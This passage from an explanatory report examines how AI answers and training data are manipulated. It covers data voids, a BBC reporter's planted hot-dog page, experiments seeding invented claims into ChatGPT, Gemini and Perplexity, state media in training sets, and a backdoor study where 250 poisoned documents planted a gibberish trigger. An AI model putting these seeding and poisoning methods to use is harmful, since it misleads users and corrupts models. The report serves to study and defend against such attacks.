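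The two sides also count different things. StratCom's total includes a link to Russia's election commission beside a correct description of Latvian voting, but not a false accusation with irrelevant links. Open state media therefore probably dominate the sources that users see on long-running subjects such as language policy, while covert operations may still be responsible for more of the outright falsehoods, especially in a story's first day or two. To test this, researchers would have to trace the claims in a large sample of ordinary answers to their original publishers, which is slow and becomes very difficult once a claim has passed through several sites.

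Counts of "hostile" or Russian sources also leave out other governments. In August 2026, the Hanover Institute, a supposed think tank with Israeli backing, published 124 reports in nine days on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism, using technology designed to get content cited by ChatGPT and similar tools (Wullman 2026, *124 reports in nine days*). StratCom's definition of "hostile" would probably not cover the institute, since Israel is not hostile to NATO. Yet the institute's choice of technology is clearer evidence of an intention to influence AI answers than anything known about Sputnik or bb.lv.

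## Data voids and the power of a single page

When chatbots repeated the false accusation against James Talarico, it was about a day old and hardly any reliable pages had covered it, which made the subject a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society introduced the term for search engines in *Data Voids* (2018). They also applied it to searches that return "deeply problematic" material.

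The two had noticed people exploiting such gaps in 2016. In an essay, Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls reading forums whose members discussed how to capture search terms that few people used. They weren't trying to bring visitors to one website, as a company with a new brand name would. They surrounded a term with many pages, so that anyone who looked it up would keep finding their view of the world. (Google later called the problem an "information gap", to avoid a name that a Microsoft employee had invented.)

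To illustrate a data void, Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory services that generate a page for every town in the country. They thought someone who published new pages about the town, with a little search engine optimization, could reach the first page fairly easily.

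Few people would have noticed, because almost nobody searched for the town. Most voids are harmless until a news event or an unfamiliar phrase makes many people look something up. To exploit a void, a manipulator has to publish the content and get people to ask about the topic, for example through talk radio or social media.

### Five kinds of void

The 2018 paper described three kinds of void. The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* has five:

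- Breaking news makes people search for places and names that nobody had written much about. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the attack to Antifa, the left-wing movement. Within hours, Newsweek ran a headline that attributed this claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution.
- Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators invent and surround with content before spreading them. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe gives the example of "crisis actors", which members of conspiracy forums coined for survivors and parents after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. It reached national news six years later, after another shooting.
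- Outdated terms are ones that publishers abandon before the public stops searching for them. Guerra and colleagues cite "social justice", a term on which antagonistic writers have displaced activists and institutions.
- Fragmented concepts are subjects with several names that lead to separate sets of pages. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially produced results with different political slants.
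- Problematic queries are offensive or conspiratorial questions that reliable publishers have not addressed in those words. One was "did the Holocaust happen?", for which search engines returned pages by Holocaust deniers.

These kinds overlap. The 2018 paper lists "black on white crime" as a problematic search term, while Guerra and colleagues treat it as a strategic new term. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a Google search for this phrase led first to the website of a white supremacist group, and that he had "never been the same since that day". News coverage of the murders then filled the void, and white nationalists moved to a different phrase.

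Some data voids arise without manipulation. Golebiewski and boyd found that image searches for "CEO" returned dozens of pictures of white men, probably because of who held such jobs, which photographs picture agencies labelled "CEO", and which ones people clicked.

### What a written answer hides

Someone who searches for the Texas town can see that the results are poor, because they are mostly automatic weather pages with few news stories. Guerra and colleagues argue that an answer engine removes these signs by turning whatever it retrieves into fluent paragraphs with a handful of links. The answer can look much the same whether it rests on fifty independent reports or on one seller's website. In their example, a parent asks whether a supplement is safe for a child, and the few pages the engine finds all come from its seller.

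Lists of links didn't protect everyone either. According to boyd, search engines at the time never indicated when there was too little information, because their designers wanted them to return something. On Bing, users went to the second page of results for fewer than 3 percent of queries. An answer engine could do better than a list by comparing the pages it finds and showing the user when they all come from one publisher. When NPR tested chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda, the chatbots failed less often, so a written answer is not always the more misleading format.

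### The hot dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, deliberately filled a data void in an experiment that took 20 minutes. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a personal website with little traffic. The article said that competitive hot dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and gave the results of a contest in South Dakota. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that answers from both systems soon included the claim that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist.

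The page almost certainly caused these answers, because an engine is unlikely to have found the claim anywhere else. However, the demonstration gives no success rate, and the subject was about as easy as possible. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the subject are a flat line, so hardly anyone would have asked about it without the BBC's article.

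Google has said that roughly 15 percent of searches in 2025 had never been made before, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. Many of these are probably new wordings of questions that plenty of good pages answer, so a new search does not necessarily indicate a data void.

### One page for each of 56 voids

In an experiment from October 2026, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi measured how often this kind of planting works. They invented 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, each designed to fit one of the five kinds of void. They kept 56 after checking that the claims were harmless and ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. One of the breaking-news claims was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. ChatGPT wrote a single page for each claim, including made-up names and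 figures so that the researchers could tell whether an answer had used the page.

The researchers put 20 pages on a website more than six years old (high visibility), 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google (medium visibility), and 15 on new sites that they left search engines to discover (low visibility). Twenty-five days after launch, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and skeptical), collecting 504 answers.

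Planted content appeared in 156 answers, or 31 percent. Without the low-visibility pages, which never appeared, the rate was 42.3 percent.

| Engine | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Gemini showed content from the old website twice as often as ChatGPT did, but content from the new sites only a third as often. Both engines received the same questions about the same pages, so a difference in subjects can't explain the gap. These two large differences cancel out when averaged over all the pages, leaving almost the same rates, 33 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for each of the others. Guerra and colleagues found no evidence that the choice of engine mattered much, but their statistical model gave each engine one overall effect, without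 letting it vary with visibility, so it could not detect this pattern.

Visibility had the strongest effect of anything the researchers tested. But the high-visibility pages were all on one website, which differed from the new sites in age, hosting and the number of links to it. They acknowledge that they can't say which of these differences mattered. Giving a page five features thought to attract citations, such as statistics and an early summary, had no detectable effect.

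How often planted content appeared in answers also depended on the kind of void: 49 percent for breaking news, 33 percent for new terms, 29 percent for outdated terms, 27 percent for fragmented concepts and 19 percent for problematic queries. Only breaking news and problematic queries differed clearly from the average after the researchers controlled for visibility and other factors. They suggest that engines favour recent pages and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

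Individual pages varied even more. Of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility, 8 appeared in none of their nine answers, while a page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine. On each engine, between a quarter and a third of the claims also changed status at least once over the last five days of testing, for example from absent to cited.

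### What the 31 percent includes

The 31 percent includes every answer in which a planted page left a visible trace, even if the answer cast doubt on the page's claim. Of these 156 answers, 144 linked to the page in their text and seven included it only in a list of sources.

Only 26.8 percent of the answers that cited or used planted content carried a warning. The rate was lowest for Gemini, at 18 percent, and about a third for ChatGPT and Sonar Pro.

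Planted content appeared in 28 percent of answers to skeptical questions, compared with 31 percent for neutral questions and 34 percent for excited ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Skeptical questions did produce more warnings, which accompanied the planted content in 41 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for neutral questions. Guerra and colleagues conclude that users can't do much to protect themselves. The two results combined are slightly more hopeful, since planted content appeared without a warning in 15 percent of answers to skeptical questions and 25 percent of answers to neutral ones.

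The experiment was too small to rule out effects of the engine or the tone unless they at least doubled or halved the odds of success, relative to the average engine or tone. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 31 percent to 47 percent, and halving them would lower it to 18 percent, so the experiment could have missed an effect that users would care about.

It also had no comparison group of well-covered subjects, so it can't establish how much the voids contributed. The researchers say a fair comparison would be hard to design because success already varies so much between subjects. Two results hint that voids matter. One of the breaking-news claims, attached to the heavily covered Epstein case, appeared in only one of nine answers. Liu and colleagues' articles also received far more citations on an invented concept than on a widely discussed question.

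Guerra and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because a real campaign could publish many pages that seem to confirm one another. The rate is plausibly a lower bound, but only for users who already know the campaign's vocabulary.

### Kremlin claims that nobody else covers

The invented claims were harmless by design, but the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British nonprofit, tested voids that already contained real propaganda. For an October 2026 report, it asked Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. It assessed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims.

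Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent, but the models differed much more in how they treated the claims they repeated. Claude presented 28 percent of them as true and flagged or contradicted 60 percent. Mistral presented 48 percent as true and flagged or contradicted 20 percent. Across all 128 answers, Claude therefore presented a claim as true about one time in five and Mistral about one time in three.

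One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. GDI asked Mistral this eight times and sorted its answers into four categories: those that found no evidence for the claim, those that repeated it with a caution that Russian claims are sometimes exaggerated, those that attributed it to Russia's defence ministry without comment, and those that stated it as fact. In the answer GDI quotes from Claude, it attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. A reader might have gathered the same information from a list of links.

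GDI says there was no mainstream coverage of the capture because it never happened. But a lack of coverage would be weak evidence on its own, since newspapers don't report the capture of many small villages. Data voids are generally difficult to test because the fewer independent reports there are, the harder it is for researchers, as well as chatbots, to establish what is true.

The 128 answers may be less evidence than they seem. If GDI asked every question eight times, they came from only 16 questions.

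The test also showed that counting links can mislead. Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so GDI had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used. Claude retrieved more state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral did, including TASS and RT or Sputnik, but drew its answers from fewer state-linked sites. Ranking the models by the sites they retrieved would have given the opposite order from ranking them by the claims they presented as true.

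### An exclusion list that left the claims in place

GDI also tested a possible remedy, which was to exclude a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the exclusion list and one answer with it.

The filter made no measurable difference to how often Claude agreed with the claims. Claude agreed in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a gap that could easily be chance. The test was so small that even a real fall of ten percentage points in agreement would have been hard to detect. Still, the result fits NewsGuard's warning that blocking known sites leaves the same falsehoods available elsewhere.

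GDI calls exclusion lists a partial solution. Golebiewski and boyd argued in 2018 that removing bad pages from a void would not work, because new ones could easily take their place. They recommended filling voids with good pages. This is possible for foreseeable subjects, such as voting procedures, but nobody can write in advance about every village or invented supplement.

### Data voids or grooming

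A publisher can groom chatbots by filling data voids, although Alyukov and colleagues treated voids as an alternative to grooming. The publisher can even create the void by coining a strategic new term. For example, there was no void around "crisis actors" until someone invented the term.

NewsGuard, whose audit Alyukov and colleagues criticized, also blames data voids. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) describes chatbots amplifying falsehoods seeded by Russia, China and Iran, and describes the propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, gives the same explanation in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Both sides blame these gaps and disagree mainly about whether anyone is deliberately targeting them.

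They also imply different things about how much publication volume matters. LLM grooming relies on mass publication. But Guerra and colleagues found that one page can be enough in a data void, so thousands of copies may add little to the chance of retrieval. If so, most of the Pravda network's output is redundant for this purpose. Researchers could test this by publishing one page each about some invented subjects and fifty each about others, which Guerra and colleagues leave to future work.

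Data voids are a less convincing explanation for StratCom's results in Latvia, where hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The shortage may have been only of independent pages in Russian, which researchers could check by counting the pages available for each question. Without such a count, the claim that a void caused a bad citation cannot be tested. Even if the count ruled out a void, it would not prove grooming, since engines may simply favour state outlets over better pages.

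## Seeding by way of training data

LLM grooming was first a concern about training data, but most tests of it have examined chatbots that can search the web. The effects of training are harder to undo, because deleting a page doesn't change a model already trained on it.

Repetition could also matter more in training than in retrieval, because each copy of a claim changes the model's parameters a little further in the same direction. But the copies have to reach the training set first. Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion web pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Deduplication also removes much of the repetition that a campaign depends on, although translations and reworded copies can escape it.

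### How much planted text survives filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comments under other people's web pages would end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, they worked with saved pages from Common Crawl. They replaced genuine comments with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the filters behind an open training set called Dolma 3. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

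P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 pages scanned. The software that separates a page's text from its menus and code kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Only 5.5 percent of the remaining pages then passed the filters for formatting, English and quality.

The result, 0.13 percent of all pages, is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Reaching it would take a comment on every page in the archive that accepts them, and moderators would have to leave all those comments online. A network with its own sites doesn't depend on other sites' comment sections or moderators, but its pages still have to pass the filters. The filters passed 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent of pages with planted ones, a difference Graf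 and colleagues do not consider significant.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In one test, this removed gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs. Propaganda that reads like ordinary prose is therefore harder to remove than more technical attacks.

### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the best evidence that published propaganda has affected commercial models through training. It reports six studies, the first five about China.

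China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party's propaganda office, sends newspapers scripts for some of their articles. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. In the first study, they searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training set made from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles for a human reader to suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Among documents about plenums of the party's Central Committee, 24 percent matched.

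The project's web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares the 1.64 percent with Chinese Wikipedia and finds about 41 times as many documents matching state text as documents from Wikipedia's site. This overstates the difference, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was 12 times as common. Only 12 percent of the documents matching state text came from a known government or news site.

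Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models had very probably seen the phrases in training, though a model can complete a slogan without endorsing it.

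The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

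The 80 percent is the share of comparisons that favored the government, so it doesn't measure how much the answers changed. The experiment also favored the articles, because they made up all of the extra Chinese training and came near the end, when new text tends to influence a model most. A commercial developer would mix them with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

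### The same question in two languages

A model that answers in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training text, so state media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. For the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

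The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

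Chinese text written without state involvement may also be more favourable to China than English text is, which alone could produce a gap between languages. The sixth study addresses that objection by covering 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. If the gap came only from people's fondness for their own country, it should appear everywhere. Instead, models' answers were more favourable to a country in its own language mainly where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest media, the language made little difference, or the answers in the local language were slightly more critical than the English ones. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text their languages have online.

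All five commercial models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues report repeating three of the studies with models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

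The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases, though some of that increase may come from changes in the method. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them answers four times as long, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. These changes matter less when comparing state-media phrases with ordinary ones, because each model completed both kinds under the same conditions.

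### What unintended influence implies for deliberate seeding

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Chinese officials wrote articles for Chinese readers, and these ended up in training sets because they were plentiful and free to read. On that view, the influence did not come from coordinated seeding.

A government that did aim at models might achieve more, and the researchers warn that their results give governments a reason to try. But the Chinese state has advantages that a covert network lacks. It can make newspapers print the same text, which other sites then copy. It can also delete criticism, whereas the operators of the Pravda network can only add pages to the web. Because a model learns from whatever text remains, removing a hundred critical articles may help a government as much as publishing a hundred favourable ones.

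The researchers expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is spoken mostly in one country. A network that writes in English can meet only the first two conditions.

### State media in small languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) measures how much state media appears in training data in different languages. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles in 114 languages. The researchers found the articles by searching FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training sets based on Common Crawl, for the web addresses of known state outlets. The paper counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but uses an existing database to distinguish them from outlets whose editorial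 line a government controls.

In English, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again from late 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, probably because those publishers had begun to block crawlers. These figures use labels from 2025, which count Voice of America and other American government broadcasters as controlled in every year. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

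The 93 percent is a share of state media pages, which made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages. Most of the rise in their share of state media comes from the loss of independent public broadcasters, and the figures leave out private newspapers. Still, a developer who wants professionally written news without paying for it now has fewer independent sources.

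State media makes up a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 percent in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. Controlled outlets account for 58.5 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. These may not all be Chinese, since the label also covers Radio Free Asia, a US government broadcaster that has published in Uyghur. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, state media makes up 7.7 percent of pages, all from independent outlets.

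For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2 percent, about an eighth of what Waight's team found. The two teams studied different training sets and used different methods. Li's team counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight's team counted copied text wherever it appeared. If most state text reaches training sets through other people's sites, a count by web address will miss most of it.

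The same articles can affect an answer without any training. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about which country 251 disputed territories belong to, and gave them state-media articles as if a search had found them. The articles made the models' English answers agree with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, and more often in 2. Wikipedia articles increased agreement in 7 of 8 combinations, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the answer key.

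Answers differed most between languages when the model received articles only from the country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. The effect was strongest with articles that these outlets had written in English for foreigners. Mixing articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made answers more consistent, but also made them differ most from Wikipedia. The experiment used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers chose the articles, which a commercial engine might never retrieve.

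### How few documents can plant a trigger

State media content enters training data in bulk, but a much-quoted result suggests that a few hundred documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They tried to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

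The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models impractical to attack. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set only gives the attacker more places to put them.

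In a second experiment, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. The number of planted documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Why a belief is harder to change

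A trigger works with so few documents because no other training text continues it differently. As a simplification, suppose a model predicts each continuation of a phrase in proportion to how often it followed that phrase in training. If n planted documents contain the phrase and m other documents continue it differently, the probability of the planted continuation is n/(n + m). An invented trigger appears nowhere else, so m is zero and the probability is 1, however large the training set.

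If 250 documents make a false claim about a famous politician and 25,000 contradict it, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If the developer doubles the training set, the number of contradicting documents doubles too, and the probability halves. Real models connect different wordings of the same claim and don't simply count documents, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it explains why the 250-document result is weak evidence about propaganda on well-known subjects. It also suggests that propaganda would work best in data voids and in languages with little text, where m is small.

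Graf and colleagues tested something closer to changing a belief. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and checked which company the models preferred in new sentences. The largest model preferred the favoured company 52.5 percent of the time without planted text, 63.7 percent when the texts made up 0.001 percent of the training data (very roughly 10,000 copies), and 71.5 percent when they made up 0.1 percent. Planted text can therefore shift a model's preference even between well-known brands, despite everything else people have written about them.

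Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. With the highest dose, the largest model's preference fell to 54.0 percent, only 2.6 points above an unpoisoned model that had received the same instruction training. A difference that small could be due to chance, because the test had 20 items for each of three pairs of companies. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the original effect and the largest about 14 percent. If this trend continues as models grow, far larger commercial models would keep very little. But Graf and colleagues tested mild preferences rather than factual claims, and Waight's team found signs of state media in finished commercial products.

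Another follow-up, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), measures how contaminated data reduces a model's general quality, not whether it changes the claims in the model's output.

### Filtering propaganda out

*TildeOpen LLM*, a paper on a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, describes one of the few documented attempts to filter propaganda from training data. Tilde first removed sites on public and custom blocklists in every language, including outlets banned under EU law and the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the company sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of them.

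The developers say they treat Russian differently because Russian law punishes people who oppose the war or depart from the state's position on LGBT people. Text from inside Russia on these subjects is therefore one-sided even when private citizens write it. This argument is reasonable and fits the Chinese evidence about censorship. But deleting whole topics also removes what exiled journalists and dissidents write about the war in Russian, and the developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They have not tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter helped.

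Blocklists alone would miss many pages that support pro-Kremlin narratives. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judged that 388 supported a recurring pro-Kremlin narrative. A blocklist combined from four public sources caught only 35 percent of these, and most of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69 percent were on mainstream news, government, international or fact-checking sites. Removing all the missed pages would also remove ordinary political argument, such as a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were backfiring on Europe.

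Language models that read each page did better. The most precise, GPT-5.4, found 69 percent of the pages that supported a narrative, and 73 percent of the pages it flagged did support one. It would be much less useful on a whole web crawl, where such pages are rarer than in search results for propaganda themes. If 1 percent of pages supported a narrative and the model's error rates stayed the same, nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

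### Whether the Pravda network has changed a released model

No published study has shown that the Pravda network's pages changed the weights of a released model. Developers may have filtered out the copies that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. The audits by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues tested answers from chatbots, most of which could search the web, and did not separate the effects of training data from those of search results.

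Researchers could look for traces with the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used. But the network only republishes, so a model that completes one of its sentences may have learned it from the original. Translation errors that appear only on the network's sites would be better evidence, though even these would show only that the model had trained on the pages. To find out whether the pages changed its answers, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without them. TildeOpen's developers were well placed to do this, but training their model once took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and they write that the cost ruled out such comparisons.

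## Generative engine optimization and what it achieves

Companies that want AI systems to recommend them use generative engine optimization (GEO), which some marketers call answer engine optimization. It works mainly by influencing the content these systems retrieve when they answer a question, rather than the data they are trained on.

Marketers first put test questions to chatbots and study the answers, much as they have long done with search engines, according to The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo*. Then they edit the company's own pages. They add statistics, quotations and references, which a model can easily reuse, and answer likely customer questions in a few self-contained sentences. They also publish comparison lists. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, published at least 60 that ranked it first among e-commerce platforms, and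 ChatGPT cited such lists when recommending platforms, according to *Major Brands Engineer AI Chatbot Recommendations Through Self-Promotional Content*, the marketing firm Truelogic's summary of a report in The Atlantic.

The rest of the work is getting coverage on other sites. Fortune (2025) reported experts' advice that companies now need more third-party mentions, so marketers court reviewers, trade magazines and other sites that engines already cite. Martinez reviews an observational study in which engines favoured such coverage, but cautions that it doesn't show that coverage causes recommendations, since companies with good products tend to get both.

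### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023), which is also the source of its most quoted number. They collected 10,000 questions and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. For 1,000 of the questions, GPT-3.5 wrote answers from the five pages. A language model then rewrote one page, picked at random, in nine ways, and GPT-3.5 answered again after each rewrite.

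Their main measure is a source's share of the words in an answer, with more weight on words near the start. For a source c,

visibility(c) = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ (words in the whole answer)

The sum covers the sentences that cite c. Here, |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. A sentence's words are divided equally among the sources it cites. The results are then scaled so that all the sources add up to 100 percent.

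Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words each. The first cites source A, the second cites B, the third cites B and C, and the fourth cites C. Splitting the third sentence's words equally between B and C gives A 20 words, and B and C 30 each. The weights for the four positions are 0.779, 0.607, 0.472 and 0.368. A scores 20 × 0.779 = 15.6, B scores 20 × 0.607 + 10 × 0.472 = 16.9, and C scores 10 × 0.472 + 20 × 0.368 = 12.1. Dividing all three scores by the answer's 80 words would not change their proportions. Scaled to 100 percent, their shares are 35, 38 and 27 percent. C has 50 percent more words than A but gets a smaller share because its words come later.

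The table shows how much each strategy raised the rewritten page's share. The second column comes from *Beyond the Vacuum*, which retested the nine strategies on the same benchmark with gpt-oss-120b, a newer OpenAI model.

| Change to the page | Gain with GPT-3.5 | Gain with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 41% | 10% |
| Add statistics | 31% | 15% |
| Improve fluency | 28% | 9% |
| Cite sources | 27% | 8% |
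| Add technical terms | 18% | 7% |
| Simplify the language | 14% | 10% |
| Sound more authoritative | 10% | 5% |
| Use unusual words | 6% | 1% |
| Repeat words from the query | −8% | 2% |

The gain of about 40 percent came from adding quotations, which raised a page's average share of the answer from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, or about 8 percentage points, in answers that already used the page. People in the trade often misstate this result. BestHub's *When AI Answers Turn Into Paid Ads*, for example, presents it as a 40 percent higher probability that an AI system will cite a page, which Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure.

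They also ran a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial engine, where quotations raised a page's share from 24.1 to 29.1 percent. But Martinez points out that they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

The drop in the second column is large, but the comparison isn't exact because a different model also did the rewriting. The best single change with the newer model was cutting the page to about half its length, which raised its share by 17 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues had not tried this.

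Adding evidence can also introduce errors. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples inserts an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots at work. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, an automated score for faithfulness fell from 8.29 to 5.08 when a model added quotations, even though its instructions forbade inventing them. The paper correctly points out that the score penalizes any departure from the original page, including true additions, but a model that adds quotations from memory will probably get some of them wrong.

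### A test that found almost no gain

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same techniques on about 1,900 queries in six areas: shopping, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. Only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and area showed a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest of these gains, about a third of a place, came from putting a short summary at the top of a shopping page.

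Moving an unedited page to the top of the material the model received had a much larger effect than rewriting the page. It moved the citation up by 2.8 places for shopping and 0.9 for web questions. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search engine optimization, which aims for that top position, still matters more than rewriting for the model.

They plausibly attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the choice of measure, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it any earlier. They also write that Aggarwal and colleagues' position-adjusted scores suggest no improvement in rank. That is hard to reconcile with the published table, where quotations raise the purely positional score from 19.3 to 27.3. The newer models probably also account for part of the difference.

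### Rewriting a page can stop an engine from finding it

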